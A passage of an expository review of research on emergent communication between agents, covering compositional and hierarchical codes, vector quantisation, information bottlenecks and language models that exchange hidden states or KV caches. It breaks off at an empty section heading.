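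Li and Bowling then tested whether a speaker that must keep teaching new listeners will develop such a code by itself. In one version, the speaker trained with the same listener for 300,000 steps. In the other, an untrained listener replaced the old one every 6,000 steps, so the speaker taught 50 in turn. Both versions reached about 97% success. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it, and new listeners learned the replacement version's codes faster.

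The effect is modest, since 0.59 is far from 1, but some individual codes were nearly perfect. In one that scored 0.97, the first symbol gave the colour and the second gave the shape. The only exception was the yellow circle, which was "ga" instead of "gc".

Bigger groups of listeners weakened the effect. With ten listeners, replaced one at a time, similarity stayed at around 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. Li and Bowling had expected a varied population to help. They suggest that abrupt changes help by making the speaker's choices more random. Gradual replacement may also have less effect because the speaker's reward is averaged over all its listeners, so one beginner among nine experienced listeners hardly changes it. Either way, the result is a problem for the argument about turnover, because most real populations change gradually.

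Iterated learning replaces the speaker, which Li and Bowling never did. Linguists such as Simon Kirby have long used this method to study how human language got its structure. Each generation learns the language from the previous one and also has to use it to communicate. In experiments with people, the language becomes more compositional over the generations because people find structured languages easier to learn.

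*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, including Kirby, 2020) adapted iterated learning to neural networks. Each generation goes through three phases. In the learning phase, a new speaker trains briefly on objects and messages from the previous generation, and a new listener then learns from that speaker. In the interacting phase, the two play a referential game and adjust to the reward, which removes ambiguous messages. In the transmitting phase, the speaker names the objects again, and its messages become the training data for the next generation.

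The learning phase has to be brief. When Ren and colleagues taught a speaker a poorly structured code, its messages were at first more structured than the code and only later matched it. If training stops early, the speaker passes on a slightly more regular code than it received, and these gains add up over the generations. In runs of 80 generations, topographic similarity rose when the researchers reset the speaker, the listener or both, and was lowest when they reset neither. Agents eventually played almost perfectly in all four versions, so the need to succeed at the game doesn't explain the difference in structure.

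Generational turnover produces compositional structure in some settings but not others. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) trained agents to communicate how many objects of each of two kinds there were. Compositional codes took over across generations with two input formats, one of them images, but didn't develop with a third.

### Describing new combinations

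The claim about new combinations is more doubtful. In a typical test, agents train on blue triangles and red circles and then see a blue circle. Chaabouni and colleagues ran many such tests, in which the sender saw an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver had to name every value from the message. They held back 10% of the combinations for testing and kept only the pairs of agents that got more than 99.9% of the training objects right.

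Agents handled new combinations much better when the training data was more varied. They failed on every new combination when objects had two attributes of ten values each, but got most of them right with a hundred values each. To check that this wasn't just the effect of having more data, the researchers took 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute. Accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%, as agents saw each value with a smaller share of the values it could be paired with.

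A code's structure made little difference to its accuracy on new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether this accuracy correlated with any of three structure scores, and found a significant correlation in only 4 of 141 settings. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because most settings had at most ten runs, so only a very strong correlation would reach significance. Stronger evidence comes from one setting, where codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

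One accurate code in the upper part of that range was partly compositional. Each object had two attributes and each message three symbols. When the other two symbols were scrambled, the receiver could still identify the first attribute from the third symbol 89% of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone but resolved the remaining ambiguities. Another code generalised just as well with a positional disentanglement of only 0.05. When any one of its symbols was scrambled, the receiver got both attributes right in at most 8% of cases.

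Agents with a clearly compositional code usually generalise, but agents can also generalise without one. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% gave more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. In the larger worlds, agents also needed spare channel capacity to communicate at all. No pair succeeded with a hundred values per attribute when the channel had just enough capacity for a perfect two-symbol code.

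Chaabouni and colleagues also kept some trained senders fixed and gave them new receivers, and here structure did help. In the setting described above, positional disentanglement correlated with learning speed at 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones, and 0.35 for a different type of network. Across all the message formats tested, the average correlations were 0.75, 0.62 and 0.61. This is direct evidence that structure helps a code spread to agents built differently, although the effect mostly disappeared with messages of twelve symbols.

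Kharitonov and Baroni argue that even this advantage depends on the task. They wrote two codes for objects with two attributes of 31 values each: a compositional one that sends the values as they are, and the entangled one that sends their difference and sum. They then trained receivers on three tasks. These are the results for one type of network, with the share of new combinations it got right followed by the passes through the training data it needed to learn the code:

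| What the receiver must output | Compositional code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| The two original values | 97%, 5.3 passes | 8%, 20.1 passes |
| Another fixed mixture of the values | 0%, 30.0 passes | 0%, 26.6 passes |
| Their difference and sum | 6%, 20.1 passes | 97%, 5.5 passes |

The results for the two codes are nearly symmetrical, with each code easy to learn when its symbols match what the receiver has to output. In a further experiment, a sender transmitted a point's position using either the usual two coordinates or coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. Receivers learned both about equally well, because the final layer of a typical network can easily undo a rotation.

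Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning and generalisation. Their results support the narrower conclusion that whether a code is well structured depends on what its users need to know. The compositional code is far better when the receiver needs the ordinary attributes, which is the most likely case if agents are to talk about colours and shapes. But a code whose parts suit one group of agents could be difficult for another group with different tasks.

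### Training agents to use structure

If success at the game doesn't reliably produce structure, researchers can train agents to develop it. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) developed Composition through Decomposition (CtD), a method that teaches agents basic concepts first and then combinations of them.

The method uses a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as the words of the code. In the Decompose phase, the sender sees 20 objects that share one concept, such as blue. It turns each object into a vector and averages the vectors, which tends to keep what the objects have in common and blur the rest. It then sends the codebook entry nearest to this average, and the receiver must find a blue object among 20 others that aren't blue. Training adjusts the networks to succeed at the game and pulls the sender's vectors and the codebook entries closer together.

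In the Compose phase, the objects share several concepts, and the sender transmits several codebook entries at once, the ones closest to its vector. For "blue triangle" it would send two. The test uses only combinations that never appeared in training. Besides accuracy, Carmeli and colleagues measured how well the codebook entries could be paired one to one with human concepts. Each cell below gives accuracy first and this matching score second, with 1 as the maximum for both:

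| Objects | Compose phase only | Decompose phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Images of coloured shapes | 0.26, 0.47 | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.89, 0.96 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| QR codes | 0.98, 0.17 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.95, 0.17 |

For the first three kinds of object, agents that had learned only single concepts could describe most new combinations. The code for the attribute lists was perfect by both measures, but its positional disentanglement was 0.05, because the order of the entries carries no meaning.

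The QR codes contain the same kind of information as the attribute lists, but there is no separate part of the image for each attribute. Agents identified the QR codes almost perfectly using messages that were close to holistic. In one example, two objects differed only in material, ceramic or leather, and the sender's messages for them had no words in common. Similarly, agents trained on the attribute lists with the Gumbel-softmax method, which uses blends of symbols during training, got 99% of new combinations right with a matching score of only 0.23. Both results support Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that agents can generalise without compositionality.

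CtD helped little with real photographs. After both phases, accuracy was 0.65 and the matching score was 0.64, compared with 0.63 and 0.58 without the Decompose phase. One reason is that the photographs in the two phases differed a lot, with one object per picture in the first phase and two or three in the second.

The method also needs a lot of human help. Someone has to group the training objects by the concept they share, so the agents learn the concepts that person chose. When the sender saw one object at a time instead of a group, its code for the attribute lists lost nearly all its structure. The researchers also set the message length to the number of concepts in each phrase and, in the main experiments, the codebook size to the number of concepts in the data. A message can't repeat a word, so the code has no proper way to describe the number 11 as two ones.

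CtD trains its sender and receiver together, so these results don't show how easily an outsider could learn the code. The sender transmits the codebook vectors themselves, though Carmeli and colleagues suggest that it could send only each entry's number if the receiver had the codebook. Pairs trained separately could still number the same 50 concepts differently, the same problem of mismatched codes that arises in Lewis's game.

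## Hierarchical abstraction: messages at more than one level of detail

Hierarchical abstraction is the ability of a code to express the same thing at more general or more specific levels. A driver looking for a parking space needs to know only that a vehicle is in the way, while a mechanic needs to know that it is a red van with a flat tyre. Researchers call codes "hierarchical" for at least three different reasons, and a code can have one of these hierarchies without the others:

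| Hierarchy | Short message | Longer message | How they are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "circle" | "red dotted circle" | The short message fits every circle |
| Precision | "about 0.75" | "about 0.8125" | The short message is a rougher estimate of the same number |
| Procedure | "build a C" | three instructions, one per block | The short message is a name for the whole sequence |

### General and specific meanings

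In an ordinary referential game, the sender has little reason to send general messages. It usually sees only the target, so it can't tell which features the receiver will need, and the safest message describes all of them. Ohmer and colleagues designed a hierarchical reference game that rewards messages at the right level of detail. The sender gets an object and a relevance vector, which marks each attribute as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). If the attributes are shape, colour and style, the object (4, 3, 1) could be a filled red circle. With the relevance vector (1, 0, 0), only the shape matters, and the sender has to communicate "circle".

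The receiver then looks for the target among ten distractors. The target shares the relevant attributes of the sender's object, but its other attributes are random. If the concept is "circle", a sender that adds "red" will mislead the receiver whenever the target is another colour. Each distractor differs from the sender's object in one relevant attribute. If the concept is "red circle", the distractors can include red squares and green circles, so neither "red" nor "circle" is enough alone.

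Ohmer and colleagues trained agents on six sets of objects, with three to five attributes and 4 to 16 values per attribute. Guessing would succeed about 9% of the time, but the agents scored almost perfectly on new objects with many attributes. New abstractions were usually harder. To test them, the researchers chose one value of each attribute that the agents never had to ignore in training. For example, an agent might have ignored colour for green and blue objects, but never for red ones. Accuracy on these cases was 85% with three attributes of 16 values each, and 94% with four attributes of eight values each.

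Some codes expressed general concepts by leaving out the attributes that didn't matter. In one of them, the symbols 12, 11 and 5 stood for an object's first, second and third attribute values, and the sender described the full object as "5 12 11". When the second attribute didn't matter, it sent "5 12 12", repeating a symbol to fill the space. Other codes seem to have had symbols that marked an attribute as irrelevant, like "any" in "a circle of any colour", although the game didn't require them. In five of the six sets, one to three symbols appeared very often in the most general messages and became rarer as the concepts became more specific.

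Agents used messages less consistently for general concepts than for specific ones. In samples of twenty descriptions of one general concept, they used between two and seven different messages. They rarely used one message for several concepts, so the trained receiver had no trouble interpreting them, but an outside agent would have more messages to learn.

The relevance vector also means that the sender never has to identify what matters. In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2025) removed this help. They built on Mu and Goodman's 2021 game, in which a concept is a set of objects. The sender sees ten targets that share a concept and ten distractors, and has to work out what sets the targets apart. The receiver sees other examples of the same concept, so the agents can't rely on peculiarities of individual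 objects. The context can be fine or coarse. If the concept is "small blue circle", the distractors share two of these three attributes in a fine context and none in a coarse one.

Kobrock and colleagues left either the most specific or the most general concepts out of training, then tested the agents on them. The agents classified 82% to 96% of the objects correctly when the most specific concepts were new to them, and 63% to 84% when the most general ones were. Half of the objects are targets, so guessing gives 50%, and 63% is a weak result.

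Becoming more specific is easier because a sender can combine words it already has. If it has described blue things and circles, it can put those words together to describe a blue circle. A sender that has described only blue circles and orange circles needs a word for "circle" alone, which it can't make by combining words. In such cases, the agents often reused messages from training. Kobrock and colleagues suggest that coarse contexts make this reuse possible. When nothing else in view is round, "circle" is enough to identify a small blue circle, so a message can come to mean "circle" before the general concept appears.

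The levels in a code depend partly on the distinctions its users have had to make. *From partners to populations* (2021) varied these distinctions using objects that differ in shape at the top level, in colour or texture below that, and in frequency or intensity at the finest level. Simulated agents settled on a successful code faster when coarse distinctions were enough. *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* examines how a shared vocabulary could grow out of local exchanges in context, given general limits on communication that may also shape human word meanings.

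### Rough and precise values

Agents that exchange vectors need another kind of control over detail, because each number in a vector can have more or fewer digits. Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the index of the nearest entry in a codebook. Qazi, Iosifidis and Zhang (2026), in *TRACE*, write the rule as

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖

Here *z* is the vector, cⱼ is entry *j* of the codebook, and *k* is the index the sender transmits. With 1,024 entries, an index takes 10 bits, however long the vectors are. The receiver looks up entry *k* in its own copy of the codebook and gets an approximation of *z*.

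Residual quantisation improves the approximation in stages. The sender subtracts the entry it chose from the vector and quantises what is left, the residual, with another codebook. The receiver adds up the entries. Suppose the sender wants to transmit 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each codebook has two entries, so each stage costs one bit:

| Stage | Codebook | Value to encode | Entry chosen | Receiver's total | What is left |
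|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.125, 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.045 |
| 3 | −0.0625, 0.0625 | −0.045 | −0.0625 | 0.8125 | 0.0175 |

A receiver that gets only the first bit can act on the estimate 0.75. The largest possible error halves at each stage, from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.0625, although an individual estimate can get worse from one stage to the next. For 0.76, the three estimates are also 0.75, 0.875 and 0.8125, and the first is the closest. Using stages also saves storage, because three codebooks of 64 entries contain only 192 vectors but allow 262,144 different sums.

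*Residual Vector Quantization for Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Perception* (Shenkut and Vijaya Kumar, 2025) uses this method to let vehicles and roadside sensors share what they detect. Each agent turns its laser scans into an overhead map of 128 by 128 cells, with 256 numbers per cell. At 32 bits per number, a cell takes 8,192 bits and the map about 17 megabytes. The paper's system, ReVQom, reduces each cell's 256 numbers to 16, then quantises these in three stages. With 64 entries per codebook, a cell takes 18 bits and the map about 37 kilobytes.

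The results below come from recordings of real traffic. The scores are average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the system finds vehicles. A detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted box and the real one is at least 30% or 50% of the total space the two boxes cover.

| Bits per cell | Score at 30% overlap | Score at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 0.589 | 0.544 |
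| 6 | 0.690 | 0.558 |
| 12 | 0.699 | 0.609 |
| 18 | 0.747 | 0.651 |
| 24 | 0.753 | 0.666 |
| 30 | 0.725 | 0.636 |
| 8,192 (uncompressed) | 0.728 | 0.657 |

Six bits provide almost three-quarters of the benefit of uncompressed sharing at the looser threshold, but only about an eighth at the stricter one. A rough message is enough for the receiver to find a vehicle, but not to place its edges accurately. More bits didn't always help. Performance dropped at 30 bits, which Shenkut and Vijaya Kumar attribute to overfitting. They also suggest that moderate compression beat uncompressed sharing because it reduces overfitting.

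These figures don't show whether a partial message would be useful. Each compressed row uses a different codebook size, but the receiver always gets the indices from all three stages. Shenkut and Vijaya Kumar leave lost data and adjustable message lengths to future work. The agents store identical codebooks from the start, so they don't have to agree on a code.

A code is nested if its short messages are contained in its longer ones. Choosing the best code for each length doesn't guarantee nesting. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best two-entry codebook is 0.25 and 0.75, and the best three-entry codebook is 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The middle entry covers values from both halves of the scale, so a sender can't reach it by adding detail to "lower half" or "upper half".

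Qazi and colleagues build a nested code from a single codebook. Their system splits the work of one model among several devices, which exchange codebook indices at each layer. After training, a clustering method picks entries that can replace similar ones and moves them to the front of the codebook. A sender with little bandwidth uses only the front of the codebook, and an 8-bit header specifies the number of bits per index for the receiver. The sender can change this number without retraining. The devices are hardly separate agents, since they all hold copies of the same model.

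### What to send first

A sender that can't transmit everything has to decide what matters most. The information bottleneck is a general rule for this decision. It keeps what a message reveals about the thing the receiver needs to know, and charges for everything else. If *X* is what the sender observes, *M* the message and *Y* what the receiver needs, the sender should minimise

I(X; M) − β · I(M; Y)

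*I* is mutual information, measured in bits, and β is the weight given to each useful bit. Suppose a water tank has eight equally likely temperatures, four of them above a safety limit, and the receiver needs to know only whether the water is above that limit. The exact temperature takes 3 bits, of which 1 is useful. With β = 2, sending the exact temperature scores 3 − 2 = 1, sending only "above" or "below" scores 1 − 2 = −1, and sending nothing scores 0. The lowest score is best, so the best message is "above" or "below". With β = 0.5, sending nothing is best. If the receiver needed to know how long to run the heater, *Y* would be different, and so would the best message.

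Mutual information is hard to calculate for a large neural network, so researchers often use a variational version that charges for an upper limit on it. The sender's network produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the message, then draws the number at random from that range. The charge for each number is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the number is pure noise and adds no penalty. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits. Training therefore favours a precise number only if it improves the result enough to outweigh its penalty.

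This penalty doesn't put the most useful numbers first, so Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added two features to do that in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*. The sender produces the numbers one at a time, each depending only on those before it. During training, the method also estimates the team's performance with whole messages and with messages cut off at a random point, and penalises any drop caused by the cut.

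They tested the method on three simulated robots that explore a grid and inspect objects in it. Each message has 32 numbers, and the receivers get only the beginning, with zeros in place of the rest. These are the average scores and standard deviations for two message lengths:

| Method | First 8 numbers | All 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with ordering | −0.2 ± 0.5 | −0.4 ± 2.2 |
| Bottleneck without ordering | −6.2 ± 21.6 | −7.3 ± 23.0 |

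Ordering made the team far more reliable. But with full messages, CommNet, the earlier system that combines agents' hidden vectors, did slightly better, at −0.1 ± 0.3.

The scoring makes it hard to tell what the robots communicated. A team can earn only about one point per run for inspecting and exploring, but it loses half a point for every step that two robots spend within three cells of each other. A gap of six points must therefore come mostly from robots crowding together. The ordered messages worked about as well with 8 numbers as with 32, so the later numbers added no measurable refinement. One likely reason is that the robots received only 30% of each message on average during training, which left little incentive to put important information at the end.

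### Names for procedures

When people repeat a task, they often start using one name for a whole series of steps. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in an online experiment where 49 pairs of people built block towers. In each pair, an instructor saw a scene with two towers and typed instructions to a builder, who couldn't see it. The scenes used only three different towers, each made of four blocks, and each combination of two towers appeared four times.

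The first time instructors described a scene, they referred to single blocks 7.3 times on average and to whole towers 0.6 times. By the fourth time, the averages were 3.6 and 1.1. Instructors began by describing where to lay each block, but later they could ask for an "upside down U". Their messages became shorter, yet the builders' accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect copy. The vocabularies of different pairs also became less alike, much as separately trained agents end up with different codes.

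In a second experiment, 20 pairs worked in separate rooms with three-block towers. Instructors recorded speech and hand gestures, and builders replayed them in a headset. In the first round, instructors described the blocks one by one and introduced a name for the tower near the end, so the description in effect defined the name. In later rounds, they used the name early in the message. Success rose from 74% to 98%. At first, 19 of the 20 builders placed the blocks on the grid one at a time. By the last round, 11 assembled the whole tower before putting it down.

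A name is worth introducing only if people will use it again. Suppose describing a tower takes three instructions, and introducing or using its name takes one. Building four towers without a name takes 12 instructions. With a name, the first tower takes four and the other three take one each, for a total of seven. If only one tower is built, the name adds an instruction without saving any.

Maeda and colleagues also modelled this process with software agents. The agents start with shared words for blocks and positions but have to settle on names for three towers and two parts of towers. Five names can be assigned to these five units in 5! = 120 ways, which the agents initially treat as equally likely. An instructor chooses messages by weighing how clearly they identify each step against the effort of producing them. In simulations, the agents learned to use the larger units. They had an advantage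 over the players in Lewis's signalling game because they already shared a basic language for showing what a new name meant.

### Why one hierarchy doesn't supply the others

A code that refines its messages step by step doesn't necessarily move from general concepts to specific ones. In the example of 0.83, the first bit means "upper half". If the scale runs from the freezing point of water to its boiling point, that bit separates 49 °C from 51 °C but groups 51 °C with 99 °C. A cook, a plumber and a nurse would each find a different dividing line more useful. The bit is a good first step for reducing numerical error, but it needn't correspond to a concept that anyone has.

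Shortened messages also can't express every concept that an object belongs to. A red dotted circle belongs to seven concepts based on its three attributes, including "red", "circle", "dotted circle" and the full description. A message with one part for each attribute has only three possible beginnings. If shape comes first, the receiver can get "circle" from a shortened message but never "red" alone. With five attributes, there are 31 concepts and only five beginnings. Ohmer and colleagues' agents avoided this limit by choosing which attributes to mention, but they needed information about which ones were relevant. A sender that puts rough information first needs no information about how much of its message will arrive, but it has to fix the order in advance.

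A rough value also differs from a general concept. "Circle" applies equally to a red circle and a green one, whereas an entry in a short codebook is one particular vector. In Qazi and colleagues' system, the receiver looks up the same stored keys and values whether that vector was an exact match or only the closest one available. This is somewhat like having "Labrador" as the only word for a dog, so that a listener takes every dog to be a Labrador.

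The two hierarchies can coincide. Shenkut and Vijaya Kumar examined a traffic scene using four entries per codebook. One first-stage entry covered 96% of the vehicle's map and 98% of the roadside sensor's. It mostly marked background, while the other three marked objects and other foreground areas, so the first stage roughly made a distinction that people also make. But nearly all of the map was background, so a code designed only to reduce error would probably make the same split. Shenkut and Vijaya Kumar don't match the other three entries to particular kinds of object.

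Named procedures also differ from general concepts in that a block is a part of a tower, while a red circle is a kind of circle. A builder who has learned what "C" means can recover every block from the name, but no one can recover "red dotted circle" from "circle". A name for a procedure can still be general in some respects. In the second tower experiment, each tower reappeared in a new position and orientation, so "C" had to cover all of these. By the last round, instructors more often gave the tower's position in both speech and gesture, which drew attention to what had changed.

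Larger units of language are not necessarily more abstract. Meta's Large Concept Models, from 2024, predict text one sentence at a time instead of one token at a time. An encoder turns each sentence into a single vector, the model predicts the vector for the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector back into words. Meta calls these sentence-sized units "concepts", but a sentence can be general or specific. "An animal made a noise" and "The neighbour's Dalmatian barked twice" each become one vector. Working with whole sentences doesn't by itself let the model move from "Dalmatian" to "animal", send a rough vector before a precise one, or name a procedure that two agents have repeated.

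People do all three in ordinary language. They can say "a vehicle" or "a red van", "about eight" or "thirteen minutes past eight", and "make tea" instead of listing the steps. None of the machine systems described here has shown all three together. A version of the tower game could test for them by varying which details matter, cutting messages off at random points, and repeating some towers. A successful code would let the receiver handle new concepts, act sensibly on incomplete messages, and build a familiar tower from its name.

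## Latent communication: language models that exchange internal states

Agents built on language models can already communicate in human language, so they don't need to invent a code. Some researchers have them exchange vectors instead, to save time or to keep information that text would lose. The sender can transmit averaged word embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache. The receiver takes these in at its input, partway through its layers or in its own cache, which requires modifying how it normally runs.

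### Averaged words

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, changed what models exchange in a debate. In an ordinary debate, two models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. With the new method, CIPHER, they never pick words. The sender computes an average of all the embeddings in its vocabulary, weighted by probability:

ē = Σᵢ pᵢ · e(i)

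Here pᵢ is the probability of token *i* and e(i) is its embedding. If the sender gives "hot" 60% and "boiling" 35%, the average is 0.6 times the vector for "hot", plus 0.35 times the vector for "boiling", plus small amounts of the other tokens' vectors. The sender uses this average as its next input and continues until the average is closest to the end-of-text token. The other model then takes the whole sequence of averages as input instead of words. After the last round, a program turns the answer into text by replacing each average with the nearest token.

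Two copies of LLaMA2-70B debated for three rounds. On arithmetic, a single answer was right 79.5% of the time, a text debate 81.1% and CIPHER 85.0%. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 60.0%, 64.8% and 66.0%. Each of these tests had 200 questions, so CIPHER's lead over text debate on the grade-school problems amounts to two or three questions. On high school maths, CIPHER scored 41.5%, barely better than the 41.3% from asking one model five times and taking the most common answer.

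CIPHER seems to help because it conveys the uncertainty in the sender's predictions. In a further experiment, the sender transmitted averages only where its next-token prediction was uncertain, and its top choice everywhere else. The debate went about as well as with full CIPHER. When the sender did the reverse, accuracy dropped sharply. But CIPHER saves no time, since the sender still produces one vector for every token it would have written, and the models must share a vocabulary.

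### Hidden states

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, send a single hidden-state vector from one language model to another. Model A processes its prompt only up to a chosen layer and writes nothing. After model B has processed its own prompt up to a chosen layer, a program replaces B's hidden state for its last token with A's. B then continues through its remaining layers to write the answer. Adding or averaging the two vectors worked less well, perhaps because the result was unlike the states B normally computes. Replacing the last token's state does little harm because B can still draw on the tokens before it.

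Ramesh and Li tested this with two games modelled on Lewis's. In one, A reads that a person is at a certain landmark, and B has to name the country the person is in. With two copies of the same model, B scored almost as well as a single model that had read both prompts, and better than it did with a text message from A. They tried 900 combinations of layers on these games, chose layer 26 for both models, and used that layer for seven reasoning tests. Their largest improvement over text was 27.0%, with less than a quarter of the computation.

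The paper's formula for computation probably overstates the saving, because it assumes that a model reprocesses its whole prompt for every token it writes. A KV cache makes this unnecessary. If each prompt, A's message and B's answer are all 100 tokens long, and A stops at layer 26 of 32, the method needs 34% of the work that communicating in text does without a cache, and 56% with one. These figures count only the tokens each model processes.

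Interlat, the system described in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, transmits many hidden states instead of one. The sender writes a plan for a task, and the receiver uses its trained adapter to take in the last-layer hidden state for each token of the plan instead of the text.

A receiver could ignore such unfamiliar vectors, so it is trained to complete the task, to make different predictions when the message comes from a different task, and to keep its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. The third aim is meant to keep the receiver from meeting the second by producing odd words. At first, training replaces some of the hidden states with ordinary word embeddings to make the message easier to use. Even so, the receiver took about 2,200 training steps to begin distinguishing matching messages from mismatched ones.

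The main test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Each cell below gives the success rate on familiar tasks, then on new ones:

| Receiver | Hidden states | Trained on written plans | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5%, 65.4% | 67.1%, 64.9% | 62.1%, 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61.2%, 57.5% | 57.9%, 50.8% | 50.5%, 44.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 70.7%, 70.9% | 69.4%, 70.8% | 63.6%, 58.4% |

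The smallest model gained most from hidden states. On new tasks, the two larger models did about as well when trained on written plans as on hidden states. On mathematics problems, written plans scored 38.4% overall and hidden states 36.9%, although hidden states did slightly better on the hardest problems.

The stronger argument for Interlat is its speed. The researchers trained a second sender to produce much shorter messages while the receiver stayed fixed. Messages as short as eight vectors gave competitive results and made communication up to 24 times faster.

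### A model that feeds on its own hidden states

Interlat's short messages depend on a technique first used within a single model. Normally, a language model turns its last hidden state into a word and takes that word's embedding as its next input. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model skips the word and uses the hidden state as its next input. It can repeat this several times before it writes anything, and each pass is a step of latent reasoning.

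Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that uses this loop in ordinary models, without further training. Interlat needs its adapter because hidden states differ from the embeddings a model expects as input. Zou and colleagues instead use the two vectors a model has for each token, one that represents it as input and one that scores it as a possible output. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix built from these:

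e = h · W_a, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in

W_in and W_out hold the input and output vectors for the whole vocabulary. The sign ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which serves as an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The resulting matrix, W_a, comes closest to turning every token's output vector into its input vector. This step improved accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests.

LatentMAS often runs as a chain of four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. They are all the same model with different instructions:

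1. The planner processes the question and takes, for example, 40 latent steps.
2. A program copies the planner's KV cache from every layer. It covers the planner's prompt as well as the 40 steps.
3. The critic starts with this cache in front of its own, so its attention can draw on the planner's keys and values as if it had computed them itself. It then takes its own latent steps.
4. The refiner does the same with the growing cache, and the solver finally writes an answer in words.

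Joining two caches needs some care because keys also encode a token's position. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) puts the receiver's instructions first. If those take up positions 1 to 50 and the sender's cache covers positions 1 to 400, both use positions 1 to 50, so the method shifts the sender's keys to positions 51 to 450. The paper uses this method only between copies of the same model.

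Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks. On average, it was 2.8% more accurate than a chain of text agents and about four times as fast. On difficult science questions, Qwen3-14B scored 52.0% in 1,475 seconds with LatentMAS and 51.5% in 9,714 seconds with text. LatentMAS is faster mostly because its agents write less. On competition mathematics, the text agents typically needed more than 20,000 tokens, while LatentMAS did as well or better with fewer than 50 latent steps. Later work builds on *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, including *SkillMem* (2026), which adds an external memory of skills to the same pipeline.

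### The argument from lost information

The usual argument that vectors are better than text has four premises:

1. A token carries at most about 17 bits.
2. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits.
3. Some of what a sender drops when it chooses a token would help the receiver.
4. The receiver can use this information if it arrives as a vector.

The bit counts are correct, but they compare one vector with one token. About 3,850 tokens have the same raw capacity as the vector, and text agents often write that much. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a chain of Qwen3-8B agents wrote about 4,600 tokens on one of the coding benchmarks. The difference is therefore how long the message takes to write, since text has no fixed limit on what it can convey.

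A hidden state can also carry much less information than it has room for. "The kettle is hot" has four tokens, so it carries at most 68 bits. In a model with fixed weights, the sentence determines every hidden state, so all the hidden states together also carry at most 68 bits, even though each has room for 65,536. The vectors add the results of computation, such as the model's inference that a hot kettle can burn someone. These results can save the receiver work, but they contain no extra information about the kettle.

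Estimates of capacity also depend heavily on their assumptions. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent reasoning in Qwen3-8B can be 377 times as efficient as text. That figure matches a count in which each of the vector's 4,096 numbers can take only three values. Counting all 16 bits of each number would raise the ratio to about 3,800.

CIPHER gives some support to the third premise, since averages helped mainly when the sender was uncertain. But a sender can also express uncertainty in words. Interlat supports the fourth premise. When Qwen2.5-7B received hidden states from a different task, its success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, slightly below its score with no message.

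A more serious objection is that if both agents have the same weights and input, the receiver could compute the sender's vectors itself, so a cache gives it no new information. In a closely related result, Zou and colleagues prove that an agent that receives a cache produces the same output as one that receives and reprocesses what the sender produced.

Any gain must then come from saved computation or from the sender exploring an idea the receiver wouldn't have. CIPHER seems to benefit from the second, since it worked best when one debater ran at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, and the other at a high one, which gives more weight to unlikely tokens. For LatentMAS, a useful control would be a single agent that takes all the latent steps itself. Zou and colleagues' single-agent baseline writes text instead, so comparing LatentMAS with it can't separate the benefit of communicating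 from the benefit of latent reasoning.

Jin and colleagues' results seem to contradict this objection. They inserted ten irrelevant sentences into solutions of maths problems and asked another copy of the model to continue. The copy succeeded 93% of the time when given a cache but only 47% when given text, and they conclude that caches are more robust to noise. Yet their method assumes that a cache is roughly equivalent to the text behind it, so the two should work about equally well. The gap may instead arise because the two receivers got different information. For example, a sender's cache covers its own prompt as well as its answer.

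The objection is weaker when the sender has a prompt that the receiver hasn't seen, as in the landmark game, though even there the receiver did best when it got both prompts as text. The objection is weakest when the models have different weights, because the sender may then know things the receiver doesn't. But different models also need a way to translate each other's vectors, so the vectors are often harder to use when the receiver has more to learn from them.

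### What a message costs to send

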